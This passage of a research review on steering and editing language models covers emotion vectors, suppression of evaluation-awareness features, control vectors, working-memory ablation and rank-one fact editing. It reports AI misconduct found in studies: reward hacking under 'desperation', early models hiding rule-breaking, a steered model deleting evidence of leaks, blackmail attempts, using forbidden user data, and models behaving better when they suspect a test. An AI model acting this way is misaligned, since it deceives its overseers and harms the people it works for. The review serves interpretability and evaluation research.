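Peiris questions whether emotions drive any of this behaviour. The model may instead represent its situation, such as how many options remain, whether anyone is watching and whether an action can be undone. People describe such situations in emotional language, so a vector built from emotional stories would pick up part of that representation. In one episode from the system card, the model tried to prove an unprovable inequality. The desperation vector became more active as the model's attempts failed, and less active once it settled for a trivial special case. By the end, the vectors for hope and satisfaction were rising, although the final proof was wrong. On Peiris's reading, they tracked whether the model had a way forward rather than whether it had succeeded.

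Peiris also sees a tension between the findings, because negative emotions seem to prevent destructive actions while desperation seems to encourage cheating. This is weaker evidence, since negative emotions could easily differ in their effects, just as fear makes people careful but desperation can make them reckless. Peiris replies that an account is hard to refute if it allows each emotion its own effect.

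Peiris also argues that real desperation should have been visible in the model's text, but an internal state could affect what a model does without affecting how it writes. Peiris later says that steering in the same experiment changed the tone but not the behaviour, which is the reverse of the result reported earlier in the paper. The steering did increase reward hacking, so the direction has some causal influence, but it is still unclear what the direction represents.

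The system card contains episodes that could help answer this. In two of them, early versions of Mythos Preview broke a rule and then hid that they had done so. Anthropic analysed these episodes with SAE features, which indicated concealment and strategic manipulation, but did not report the emotion vectors. Peiris proposes measuring the emotion vectors in the same episodes. If they stay flat while the concealment features are active, whatever drives the behaviour lies outside the directions the emotion vectors cover. Peiris also suggests applying SAE features to the failed proofs, to see whether features for reward hacking become active before the desperation vector does.

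Steering a language model towards calm could work like subtracting the cheese vector in the maze network, by making the model act as if it had plenty of options. If so, the model would cheat less while the steering lasted, but it would still be willing to do the same things when it ran out of options.

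## What breaks when a feature is suppressed or removed?

Engineers might try to get rid of an unwanted motive, such as a readiness to cheat, by suppressing or removing the feature that represents it, without giving the model a new goal. In some experiments, suppression made models less capable, and in others it made them more willing to help with harmful requests. It also sometimes left part of the target in place.

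### Zeroing, projecting out and steering against

To set an SAE feature to zero, a researcher runs the SAE on the model's activations, replaces that feature's strength with zero and puts the rebuilt activations back into the model. An SAE never rebuilds activations perfectly, so the researcher should also add back what it missed so that the model doesn't lose that too. Together, these steps subtract the feature's direction multiplied by the SAE's estimate of its strength. Projecting out the direction also subtracts cross-talk, and steering against it subtracts a fixed amount at every token.

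Suppose the miner's network represents nearby coal at strength 2, cross-talk adds 0.5 to the readout, and the SAE estimates the strength at 1.8. Zeroing then subtracts 1.8 units of the coal direction, projection subtracts 2.5, and steering against coal at strength 4 subtracts 4. In a tunnel with the same cross-talk but no coal, the SAE should estimate zero, so zeroing changes nothing, but projection still subtracts 0.5 and steering still subtracts 4. In that tunnel, a feature that overlaps with coal by 0.1 would shift by −0.05 under projection and by −0.4 under steering.

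Most experiments on content close to goals steer against a direction, which is the least selective operation. Steering can also push the target's readout far below zero, to values the network may never have produced in training.

### Undoing a trait that training instilled

Narrow training can change a model's character broadly. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may become malicious in unrelated conversations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes attempts to undo or prevent such changes in two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers focused on evil, flattery and making up facts. For each trait, they computed a "persona vector" from responses with and without it, as in contrastive activation addition. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the final vector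 comes from the layer where steering has the strongest effect.

The researchers then trained the models on data that brings out these traits. One dataset consisted of math problems with wrong answers, and training on it increased all three traits. Steering against the persona vectors afterwards reversed the changes but also lowered the models' MMLU scores.

The researchers had more success when they steered towards the bad trait during training. Training adjusts the weights until the model's answers match the data. If matching the data requires a shift towards evil and the added vector already supplies it, training pushes the weights less in that direction. The researchers stop adding the vector when training ends, and the model has less of the trait than it would have acquired without steering. This method caused little or no drop in MMLU scores.

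Interference could explain why steering against a trait after training lowers MMLU scores more than steering during training. Steering after training shifts every overlapping feature at every token for as long as the model is in use. If developers steer only during training, the model is later used without any edit that could interfere with its other features. But the persona vectors may capture something besides the trait, such as carelessness about facts, and subtracting the vectors would change that too. The MMLU scores can't distinguish between these explanations.

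Steering during training is also of limited use for editing goals. Developers have to know in advance which trait the data will produce and already have a direction for it. They could use this kind of steering to keep the miner from learning to want coal, but not to change the goal of a miner that has finished training.

### Making a model less aware of tests

A safety test is informative only if the model behaves the same way outside it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 often remarked that a scenario looked like a test, so Anthropic investigated whether its good behaviour depended on noticing this, and reported the work in the model's system card. The researchers chose 14 directions that might represent evaluation awareness: ten SAE features, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "fantasy / fiction", and four contrast vectors. Each contrast vector was the difference between the model's activations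 on two short prompts, such as one that called a scenario fictional and one that called it real. The researchers steered against each direction separately, about as strongly as they could without making the output incoherent.

| Test | Responses that mentioned a test, without steering | Misconduct without steering | Misconduct with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 invented temptations | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the direction |
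| 50 chances to sabotage research | 100% | 0% | up to a few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

In the invented temptation scenarios, steering against any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less often, but only some of these edits caused misconduct. As a control, the researchers steered against ten randomly chosen SAE features at the same strength as the other SAE features. This reduced mentions of tests by less and caused no misconduct. Even after the most harmful edit, the model misbehaved slightly less often than the older Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in about 11% of these scenarios without steering.

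The misconduct might be a direct result of the edit's intended change. If the model behaves well partly because it thinks it is in a test, removing that belief should make it behave worse. The misconduct would be collateral damage if the edit also removed something else that good conduct depends on, such as careful reasoning.

It can be hard to tell why an edit changes a model's behaviour. In one scenario, an AI assistant has been leaking its company's techniques to students and can delete the evidence unseen during a maintenance window. The unedited model refused to delete it and didn't mention a test. When the researchers steered against the contrast between "undergoing testing" and "having a conversation", the model deleted the files without discussing whether it should. Anthropic suggests that the edit may have led the model to take every available action without considering the ethics,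 or that it may have impaired the model's reasoning. The direction could also combine awareness of tests with ethical behaviour, but Anthropic considers this less likely because the prompts used to create the contrast vectors don't mention good or bad conduct.

Steering against a contrast vector also pushes the model towards the other side of the contrast. Here, the other side was a conversation with a user, although the scenario contained no user. The steered model began its response by saying it would be happy to help, so the edit may have made it more eager to please instead of less suspicious. *Steering towards automated grading degrades alignment* examines the same ambiguity in a vector that contrasts human with automated graders, where bad behaviour could come from moving towards the automated grader or away from the human one. In the paper's tests, steering towards a human grader reduced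 misalignment.

In longer conversations, where another AI model tried to provoke misconduct, the edits seemed to affect Claude's choices more than its knowledge. With the "fake or suspicious content" feature suppressed, Claude trained a model on user data marked "do not use" while writing that this violated the policy. Across these conversations, the edits mainly made Claude comply with harmful instructions, and did not make it pursue harmful aims of its own. A feature for suspicious content probably also helps a model recognise fraud and manipulation, so suppressing it could make Claude more compliant even if it did not change whether Claude thinks it is being tested.

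Anthropic also checked whether these features matter without steering. From 1,000 responses by an earlier version of the model, it examined those that didn't mention a test. In these responses, the activity of four of the SAE features predicted misalignment slightly better than chance. This is evidence of a weak link between evaluation awareness and good conduct.

### Repeating the experiment on later models

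For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used only contrast vectors and steered all layers at once. It built the control vectors the same way, from pairs of sentences unrelated to safety, such as one about a train arriving at a station and one about a train leaving. One of the four target vectors moderately increased misconduct in the automated audits, mostly by making the model cooperate with misuse and with harmful instructions from whoever had set it up. The other three and the controls had much smaller effects. Rates of blackmail and research sabotage stayed near zero, and scores on two sets of practical biology questions did not change significantly.

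Anthropic gives two possible explanations. Opus 4.6 may be more willing to help with misuse in deployment than the tests indicate. Alternatively, asking whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse. If so, suppressing that question would also weaken the model's ability to recognise misuse.

In Claude Mythos Preview, suppression again increased cooperation with misuse but had limited effects on deception and power-seeking, according to the summary in *Evaluation Awareness*. In Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic found a slightly larger effect on deception and on leaving out important information than in earlier models, though it called this effect modest too.

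### Unrelated vectors that changed blackmail rates

The UK AI Security Institute's Model Transparency Team tried Anthropic's method on GLM-5, an open model, in a scenario where an AI assistant can blackmail someone. The details come from Smith's *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-generated news summary of the team's write-up. One control vector, the difference between placing a book on the bottom shelf and placing it on the top shelf, changed the rate of blackmail about as much as a vector for evaluation awareness did. Steering towards the bottom shelf usually led to blackmail. When the team steered towards the top shelf, the model never blackmailed anyone and often said that it was in an evaluation.

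These opposite effects make a general breakdown unlikely, since a breakdown should look much the same whichever way the vector points. The team also monitored scores for mathematics and tool use to check that steering hadn't broken the model. Overlap would explain the reversal, because changing the sign of an edit changes the sign of every shift it causes. A link the model has learned, perhaps between "top" and being good, would also explain it. Neither explains why the effects sometimes grew and then shrank as the team increased the strength. That could happen if a strong enough edit activates further features that counteract the original effect.

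A control vector is meant to show how much a disturbance of the same size changes behaviour when its content is irrelevant. If the controls do nothing, the target's effect probably comes from what it represents. If a vector about bookshelves can change the rate of blackmail, a similar change from an evaluation-awareness vector is weak evidence that evaluation awareness matters. The target's effect would have to stand out from those of many unrelated vectors. If the target were no different from 19 controls, and researchers had chosen it in advance, it would still have a one in 20 chance of having the largest effect.

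Choosing the most effective of several targets weakens the evidence. If ten target features and ten controls were no different, the largest effect would still come from a target half the time. It is more convincing that several of the directions Anthropic tested in Sonnet 4.5 led to misconduct and none of its ten controls did. However, those controls were matched in length only to the SAE features. The contrast vectors, including the one that led the model to delete files, had no matching controls.

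The source of a control also matters. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that models react more sharply to a change along a single candidate feature than to a change towards a mixture of two. The difference between two real sentences probably lies along directions that later layers use, whereas a random direction mostly does not. Unrelated sentences are therefore stricter controls than random directions, but less neutral, because they may contain something relevant to the behaviour. The team still thinks Anthropic's experiments probably reveal real differences between how models act inside and outside tests.

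Researchers don't need to rely on controls if they know how the edited model should behave. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to add optional labels called type hints to its Python code during evaluations but not in ordinary use. Steering then made it act during an evaluation as it would in ordinary use. To test a goal edit in the same way, researchers could train a second agent on the new goal and compare the edited agent to it. The Craftax experiment came close to this by comparing the agent that had grafted weights to a fully retrained copy.

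### Removing a model's working memory

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a much larger removal. For each word in Claude's vocabulary, the researchers found the direction in activation space that makes the model more likely to say that word later. Together, these directions make up what they call the J-space, which they argue acts as a kind of working memory. It can hold a few dozen concepts at once and makes up under 10% of the model's internal activity.

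When the researchers removed the most active of these directions throughout a text, Claude still wrote fluently, and it answered multiple-choice questions and found facts in passages about as well as before. But it could barely do multi-step reasoning, and it wrote worse summaries and rhymes than a much smaller intact model. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June* reports that removing the ten most active directions at each position was enough to ruin translation and analogies as well.

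This edit would badly affect an agent that has to plan, but an evaluator who tested it only with a multiple-choice benchmark could conclude that it had done almost no harm. The MMLU scores in many steering studies may miss this kind of damage, particularly when the model answers without writing out its reasoning.

Smaller edits to the J-space were more precise. Replacing "France" with "China" changed Claude's answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency, as expected if all four draw on one shared representation. If a planner's target were stored like this, retargeting might be fairly simple. However, replacing "Spanish" with "French" while Claude read a Spanish passage made it name a French author when asked for someone who wrote in that language, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Well-practised skills seem to bypass the J-space. If the miner's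 habit of approaching coal is equally automatic, an edit to its working memory might change its stated goal without changing where it goes.

The researchers also used this method to make Claude Sonnet 4.5 less aware of tests, removing 28 directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional" in a blackmail scenario. The share of responses that mentioned a test fell from 71% to 3%, and Claude attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 responses, up from none. Steering against evaluation awareness had produced misconduct at similar rates in the same model, so the effect isn't specific to this editing method.

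Removal can also undo a value that developers want to keep. In another experiment, Anthropic trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to express its principles when reflecting on a finished task, without training how it behaved during the task. Its dishonesty score on a test of fabrication fell from 0.25 to 0.07. When the researchers removed the directions this training had added, the score rose to 0.22, cancelling about five sixths of the improvement.

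### When an ablation misleads

Suppose an engineer sets an SAE feature labelled "wants coal" to zero and the miner behaves exactly as before. The miner may have no such goal, but there are other explanations.

The SAE may divide the network's content differently from the network itself. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, July 2026), an audit of SAE features, describes one example called "feature absorption". An SAE feature for a general concept can stay inactive when the concept is plainly present because more specific features have taken over. A feature for wanting coal might be silent in caves if the SAE also has one for wanting coal in caves. Zeroing the general feature would then leave the goal intact in caves, where the miner digs. A single SAE feature can also match many concepts. When Bal compared 83 concepts with the SAE features of GPT-2, a small language model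 from 2019, a handful of features were the closest match for dozens of unrelated concepts. Zeroing one of these might disturb several things at once.

Other parts of the network may also keep the behaviour going, either because they hold a copy of the same content, as the maze network seemed to, or because they take over the removed feature's job. Some of the best evidence for surviving content comes from Opus 4.6. Steering almost stopped the model from mentioning tests in the blackmail scenario, but Anthropic still found signs that it was aware of being tested in a fairly large share of responses, using a tool that describes activations in words. A model may also work around an ablation in its written reasoning. Removing parts of the J-space did far less harm to Claude's mathematics when it wrote out its steps, presumably because it could read its intermediate results from its own text.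 A feature's visible signs can therefore disappear while the feature remains, or persist after the feature is gone. This is still a practical problem for evaluation awareness, which Anthropic described in June 2026 as significant in Claude Mythos 5 and not always put into words.

An SAE feature can also match the right direction and still have no causal role. Bal tested this in a toy network like those of Elhage and colleagues, where the true features are known. The network compressed 32 features into eight dimensions and learned to represent 22 of them well. Bal trained SAEs on its activations and matched each of the 22 features with the SAE feature closest to it in direction. In a degraded SAE, 17 of the 22 matches were never active when the true feature was present, so ablating them had no effect. In a well-trained SAE, this was true of two. Some of the inactive matches had a cosine similarity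 of up to 0.9998 with the true feature. In GPT-2, only seven of the 83 concepts had a close match, and one of those seven was causally inactive.

Superposition itself causes some of these failures. When two features point in opposite directions, an SAE feature aligned with one counts as a match for both, because researchers usually ignore the sign when matching. But an SAE feature responds only to positive readouts, so this one stays inactive when the opposite feature is present. Better SAE training doesn't fix this. The remaining failures occurred in the degraded SAE, which keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features for each input and so can drop the right one.

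An edit that removes nothing will score perfectly on every test of side effects, so researchers who report that an ablation did no damage also need to show that it removed its target. Ablation results also may not carry over to steering. For five pairs of opposite features in Bal's toy network, zeroing the matched SAE feature had no effect on the true feature, but steering with the same SAE feature changed it strongly and selectively.

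## What do failed edits to stored facts show about edits to goals?

Engineers would need to edit an agent's weights to retarget it permanently. Researchers have rarely edited goals this way, but they have made many thousands of edits to facts, such as which city a landmark is in. A single edit usually does little harm, though some have wrecked a model, and long series of edits often do. Research on these failures also includes the most explicit mathematical argument that superposition causes collateral damage.

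### How a rank-one edit works

Each layer of a transformer contains a small network called an MLP, which processes one token at a time. Its first matrix and a nonlinear step turn the token's activations into a vector called a key. Its second matrix, W, turns the key k into a value, Wk, which the layer adds to the residual stream. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) treats W as a store of keys and values. When the model reads "Space Needle", the MLP forms a key, and W returns a value that helps the model answer "Seattle" if it is later asked for the city.

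"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" tested how GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, recalls 1,000 facts. Adding noise to the subject's name lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the original activations only at the name's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. MLPs accounted for much more of the recovery than attention did. The middle-layer MLPs therefore seem to retrieve much of the model's stored information about a subject when the model processes the end of the name.

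Their editing method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), has three steps:

1. Find the subject's key by averaging the keys at the last token of its name, with different random text before it.
2. Search for a new value that makes the model give the new answer, such as "Paris", without changing what kind of thing it takes the subject to be.
3. Change W so that the key returns the new value.

The third step has an exact solution. Let δ be the difference between the new value and the old one. The editor adds a matrix Δ to W, and Δk must equal δ. Many matrices satisfy this, so ROME chooses the one that changes the values of all other keys least, as measured by the sum of the squared changes:

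Δ = δ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k).

Here C, the matrix of all keys multiplied by its own transpose, describes how keys vary across ordinary text. The edit is called rank-one because it can only change the output along one direction, δ.

### The interference term

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, worked out what this edit does to everything else in the store. If we multiply Δ by another key, kⱼ, its value changes by pδ, where

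p = (kᵀC⁻¹kⱼ) / (kᵀC⁻¹k).

The other fact's value shifts by 1% of the edit if p is 0.01, and by the full edit if p is 1.

The C⁻¹ in this formula whitens the keys, meaning it rescales them so that they vary equally in all directions. The numerator is then the dot product of the two whitened keys, and the denominator is the squared length of the edited one. If both whitened keys have the same length, p is their cosine similarity.

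Suppose a store holds two facts, with keys (2, 1) and (2, −1). The editor can change either fact without affecting the other, even though their keys have an overlap of 0.6. The keys overlap because both are large in the first entry. Whitening removes this shared tendency and turns them into (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), which are at right angles, so the interference is zero.

This stops working if the store also holds a third key, (2, 0), because three keys can't all be at right angles to each other in two dimensions. An edit to the first fact then changes the second by −0.2 times the edit and the third by 0.4 times. An edit to the third changes both of the others by the full amount of the edit, so editing one fact can change another much more than editing the second would change the first.

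The same limit applies to larger stores. Suppose C covers all m keys, each with d entries, and let ℓ stand for kᵀC⁻¹k. The squares of p over all the keys then sum to 1/ℓ, which includes 1 for the edited key itself. Across the m keys, the values of ℓ sum to d, so 1/ℓ is at least m/d on average. That gives

average sum of squared interference ≥ m/d − 1,

which is the same minimum as for feature directions in activation space. Lossless editing of every fact is therefore possible only if the store holds no more keys than it has dimensions.

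### How much do stored facts overlap?

Hu and colleagues measured p, the interference between pairs of facts, for 128 facts in 11 models from the GPT-2, Pythia, GPT-J and Llama families, with up to 13 billion parameters. They found non-zero interference in every layer of every model. Most values were close to zero, and positive and negative values balanced out, but the distributions had heavy tails, so a few pairs interfered strongly.

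Within each model family, the values were more concentrated around zero in larger models. Hu and colleagues take this to mean that larger models have less superposition, which would make them easier to edit. They measured the concentration by kurtosis, which is high when a distribution has a sharp peak and a few extreme values. Kurtosis is only an indirect measure of the typical overlap, because a few extreme pairs can raise it. Whitening, which spreads keys out evenly, also partly explains the near-right angles. Before whitening, the keys showed no tendency towards right angles.

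Some of the strongest overlaps may come from names that end in the same token rather than from a shortage of room. In the first layer of GPT-J, p was 1.00 for seven pairs of facts, and the next highest value was only 0.13. One pair was the native languages of Vladimir Mayakovsky and Vladimir Bukovsky, and another was the makers of Windows 8.1 and Mac OS X 10.1. Hu and colleagues suggest that the model treats such facts as closely related, but the shared last token is a simpler explanation. GPT-J's first MLP receives each token before attention has added anything from the surrounding words, so all names with the same last token have the same key there. Editing methods usually change later layers, where keys carry more context.

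Even there, two facts about the same subject have almost the same key. *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (2025) reports that when researchers edited two facts about one subject in GPT-J, the first edit succeeded much less often than when the facts were about different subjects. The formula predicts this because p is then close to 1, and the second edit changes the first fact's value by nearly its full size.

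### Does the damage grow linearly?

After n edits, an unrelated fact's value has moved by

p₁δ₁ + p₂δ₂ + … + pₙδₙ.

Hu and colleagues conclude that interference will "accumulate linearly and eventually tend toward infinity". That is true only if the terms line up. If every edit has the same size and an interference of 0.01, the total depends heavily on the signs:

| Number of edits | Total if all effects align | Typical total if signs are random |
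|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 edit | 0.1 edits |
| 1,000 | 10 edits | 0.3 edits |
| 10,000 | 100 edits | 1 edit |

Their measurements support the last column, because the values of p centre on zero. The changes δ also point in different directions when the facts are unrelated, which causes further cancellation. To illustrate the damage, they edited GPT-J repeatedly with ROME until it forgot unrelated facts. Its confidence in those facts fell gradually as the edits accumulated, but that doesn't show that the interference grew linearly.

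In *DeltaEdit*, Cao, Cai and colleagues (2025) directly measured the accumulated interference between edits. Edits began to fail as interference grew, and performance dropped sharply once it passed a certain level, much as the filter in a toy network removes small disturbances but lets large ones through. They also compared two successors to ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit. Unrelated inputs activated the edits much less in AlphaEdit than in MEMIT, but AlphaEdit still failed eventually. They therefore argue that overlap between the value changes matters as well as overlap between the keys.

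The growth also depends on how the editor computes each change. In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved upper bounds on the size of the edited weights. If each edit ignores the earlier ones, the bound grows linearly with the number of edits. If the editor adds the earlier keys to C to reduce how much each new edit disturbs them, the bound grows only logarithmically. The bound stays constant under their own method, which updates the weights after each edit to what they would have been if the editor had made all the edits at once.

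In tests on Llama-3-8B, MEMIT and AlphaEdit failed within 2,000 edits made one at a time. With a new method, Qwen3-8B gave the new answer for 98.8% of edited facts after 1,000 edits and 91.3% after 10,000, while its MMLU accuracy fell only from 72.5% to 70.5%. But the model gave the new answer to reworded questions only about half the time. Its score for keeping its original answers to unrelated prompts was just 11.3% after 1,000 edits and 8.8% after 10,000.

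The weights can keep changing under a constant limit, and their size in the first edited layer rose by about a quarter between the 1,000th and 10,000th edits. Still, a model with overlapping keys can survive thousands of edits if the editor computes them well, so superposition doesn't make linear damage unavoidable.

### When edits make a model collapse

A single edit can ruin a model. In *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) used ROME to teach GPT-J that Elon Musk had acquired Twitter, and the model stopped producing coherent text. They found similar cases in GPT-2 XL and Llama-2-7B, but only some of the facts they tried had this effect. When they edited GPT-J with a second set of facts, no edit caused a collapse.

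The usual check for side effects can miss such a collapse. When Yang and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to attribute Apple's program Motion to Microsoft, the model passed a test of whether its unrelated answers stayed the same. But its perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose to 6,275, and its accuracy on two-choice questions about everyday physics was 54.6%, close to guessing. Another edit, which moved Vanderbilt University to Toronto, failed the same test but left perplexity at 68 and accuracy at 70.8%.

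The editing method, rather than overlap, may cause some collapses. Cao and colleagues cite studies that traced collapse during repeated editing partly to ROME's use of two inconsistent kinds of key.

More recent methods tolerate more edits, but many still fail. In *Energy-Regularized Sequential Model Editing on Hyperspheres* (2025), researchers stopped at 5,000 edits to Qwen2.5-7B because further edits caused severe collapse with every method they tried. *Understanding Robustness of Model Editing in Code LLMs* (2025) reports on edits that taught models about changes to programming tools. After a series of edits with ROME, MEMIT or two other methods, the models solved none of the test problems in most settings, even with five attempts at each. One model only repeated the word "def". Models edited with GRACE, which stores edits in a separate memory, did best, solving 52–58% of the problems.

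*Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares weight edits with SCR, a retrieval system that keeps new facts as text and gives the relevant ones to the model. The table shows the results for a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Reliability is the share of edited facts that the model states correctly, and portability is its accuracy on questions whose answers follow from an edited fact.

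| Method | Reliability, one edit | Reliability, many edits | Portability, one edit | Portability, many edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 3% | 3% | 4% | 4% |
| ROME | 36% | 1% | 18% | 0% |
| AlphaEdit | 43% | 46% | 9% | 8% |
| SCR | 85% | 90% | 42% | 45% |

Ten ROME edits lowered the model's average accuracy on reasoning tests by only 2.7 points, but 100 edits brought it close to zero. AlphaEdit left reasoning almost intact after 100 edits. Its main problem was that the model could rarely use the new facts to answer other questions.

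Ren and colleagues attribute collapse to directions in which a model's activations normally vary little. Even a small shift along such a direction is large compared with the usual signal, and later layers may react strongly to it. Like Hu and colleagues, they derive linear growth for edits whose effects align, but they treat it as a worst case. They also find that the low-variance directions move as edits accumulate, so a calculation based on fixed directions may underestimate the damage.

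Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, point instead to the strongest directions in the weight matrices, which repeated edits gradually disrupted as general abilities declined. Both kinds of disruption could occur in the same model, since one account concerns activations and the other weights. Neither kind requires two facts to have overlapping keys.

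### Old answers that come back

An edit can also appear to work and then fail in a new context. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (Xie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes a model edited to name Donald Trump instead of Joe Biden as president. The model gave the new answer when asked directly, but went back to Biden when the prompt began with the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?"

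Xie and colleagues tested three kinds of opening text: a question containing the old answer, the old answer repeated, and an encyclopedia summary about it. After the summary, Llama-3-8B returned to the old answer in 73% of cases with AlphaEdit, 55% with ROME and 53% with MEMIT. After a question, the rates were 35% to 38%. These rates are much higher than they would be for ordinary edits, because they had selected facts for which such reversions occurred. Still, the results show that edits can score almost perfectly on standard tests and revert often.

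To find the cause, the researchers replaced activations from a normal prompt with those from a prompt that triggered the old answer. The opening text weakened the new answer in the earlier layers, where the model processes the subject. Certain attention heads in later layers then brought in the old answer. The edit had changed one place where the model looked up the fact but left related content elsewhere unchanged.

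Ren and colleagues saw something similar in their reasoning model. An edit could make the correct next word more likely, but the model would then generate reasoning based on the outdated fact and reach the old answer. Sometimes the reasoning included a made-up explanation that kept it consistent.

### Does a goal have a key?

An editor can use a fact's subject to identify where to make a change and where to avoid one. If the edit is to the Space Needle's location, answers about that location should change and nearly everything else should stay the same. ROME's calculation accounts for this by minimising changes to the values of other keys.

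Editing a goal, unlike editing a fact, requires separating the goal from other behavior in the same situations. To change the miner's goal from coal to iron, the editor has to change its choices in caves, forests and tunnels without changing how it digs or avoids lava there. There may be no single key that represents the miner's goal.

A goal would be easiest to edit in a miner with an explicit target that its planner always looks up with the same key. One rank-one edit might then be enough. This could be easier than updating a model's knowledge, which requires many separate edits whose damage can accumulate. But the studies of trained agents found no single target of this kind.

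If the miner instead uses a different key in each context, an edit made for caves will carry over to forests only in proportion to p. With a p of 0.3, forests would receive 30% of the change, which might be too little to alter what the miner does there. The editor could repeat the edit for every context, but those edits might accumulate more damage than edits to unrelated facts. Changes from Seattle to Paris and from French to Russian push values in different directions, so their side effects partly cancel, whereas every change from coal to iron would push in roughly the same direction. The side effects could then cancel only through differences in the sign of p, and those signs might not be random if the contexts have much in common.

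The editor could also look for something that all the contexts share and use that as the key. The edit would then apply at every token, including those where the miner is only deciding how to dig. Since p would be close to 1 throughout, the layer would add nearly the same vector to the residual stream each time. Steering does this too, so the edit would have the same side effects as steering, and they would be permanent.

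An experiment on moral judgements gives some idea of how well an edit works when its target has no fixed name. In *CounterMoral*, Ripa and Davies (2026) edited GPT-2 XL to make unusual judgements, such as that cheating on an exam illustrates creativity rather than dishonesty, using the description of the action as the subject of the edit. After edits with ROME, the model almost always gave the new judgement for the original wording. The average success rate was 79% when they reworded only the verb linking the action to the judgement, and 27% when they reworded the action.

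This fits the mathematics, since a new description of the same action produces a different key. The edit seems to have attached the judgement to a phrase instead of to cheating itself. The researchers also tried LoRA, a method that trains a small set of additional weights, and the new judgements held in 86% of cases when they reworded the action. Ripa and Davies suggest that models may spread moral judgements more widely through their weights than they spread facts, but the choice of key could explain ROME's result without that assumption. All the edits had very little effect on judgements of similar actions, although the researchers describe their test of this as limited.

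Even a moral judgement is easier to locate than a goal, because the prompt states the action. A goal also has to combine with the agent's knowledge, much as an edited fact has to combine with a model's other facts before the model can draw conclusions from it. AlphaEdit's low portability suggests that a weight edit can change what a model says about a subject without changing much of what it infers. A miner edited this way might acquire something closer to a habit than a goal, walking towards iron when it sees some but never planning ahead to get it.

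Reversion could be a greater problem for goals than for facts. Xie and colleagues had to put the old answer into the prompt to bring it back, but a miner will come across coal during its normal work. If the edit leaves some of the old goal in place, each coal seam could reactivate it. Testers who checked the miner only in mines without coal would think the edit had worked.

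## Is superposition the cause of the side effects?

Superposition probably causes some side effects, but the best evidence suggests it isn't the main cause when steering is moderate. Structural coupling could explain many of the other side effects, and a strong enough edit might disrupt even a network whose features don't overlap.

### Four possible causes

Suppose an engineer makes the miner want iron more, and it becomes careless around lava. At least four things could explain this:

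- Chance overlap: the network has too little room to keep unrelated features apart, and the directions for iron and lava happen to lie close together.
- Association: iron and lava often appeared together in the mines where the miner trained, so the network represents them in similar ways.
- Later computation: later layers use the desire for iron to work out how much risk to take, which changes how the miner treats lava.
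- Abnormal activations: the edit pushes the activations outside the range that later layers learned to handle, and the miner gets worse at everything, including avoiding lava.

Association and later computation are both forms of structural coupling, but they make different predictions.

| Cause | Do the two features affect each other equally? | If the editor reverses the edit | A random direction of the same length | A second network trained on the same data |
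|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance overlap | Yes | The side effect reverses | Does similar harm | Has different side effects |
| Association | Roughly | The side effect reverses | Does little | Has the same side effects |
| Later computation | Often not | The side effect usually reverses | Does little | Usually has the same side effects |
| Abnormal activations | The harm doesn't depend on the pair | The harm remains | Does similar harm | Suffers similar harm |

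Two unrelated features should overlap about as much as two random directions do, so random directions are a useful test. If chance overlap caused most side effects, steering along a random direction would disturb other behaviour about as much as steering along a real one.

The prediction about a second network comes from a toy experiment by Olah and colleagues. They trained two small networks on the same task from different random seeds, each with 100 features in 20 dimensions. The connections needed for the task were strong in both networks, but the accidental connections caused by overlap were unrelated between the two. Longer training made the accidental connections more orderly, but they still didn't match.

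Even without any of these causes, a side effect can occur because other features have contaminated the steering direction, a problem that *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* warns about.

### Fifty steered behaviours

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues measured side effects on a large enough scale to test several of these predictions. They listed 67 behaviours, such as taking initiative, giving examples and detecting harmful intent, and built a steering direction for each from the difference between average activations. Of these directions, 52 reliably changed the behaviour they were built for in Gemma-3-4B, 52 in Gemma-3-12B and 47 in Qwen2.5-7B.

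The researchers steered each model at five strengths while it answered 96 prompts, which ranged from coding questions to borderline harmful requests. Another language model rated every answer for all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. For each pair of behaviours, the researchers measured the side effect as the slope of a line through these ratings as the strength increased. They used only strengths at which the text stayed fluent and varied, so their results provide little evidence about very strong edits.

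Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a statistically significant side effect, typically of 0.20 to 0.25 points. The largest effects in the smaller Gemma model were above one point. For example, steering it to explain policies more clearly raised its initiative score by 1.09. Steering initiative, which is closer to a motive than most of the other behaviours, changed 36 other behaviours in that model, while steering the detection of harmful intent changed only nine.

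Random directions, by contrast, moved the ratings by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the normal strength. If chance overlap or abnormal activations caused side effects this large, random directions should cause them too, so this result is evidence against both explanations. But the control used only six measurements and one random seed. Directions built from real but unrelated sentences can have much larger effects, as the bookshelf vector did on GLM-5's rate of blackmail.

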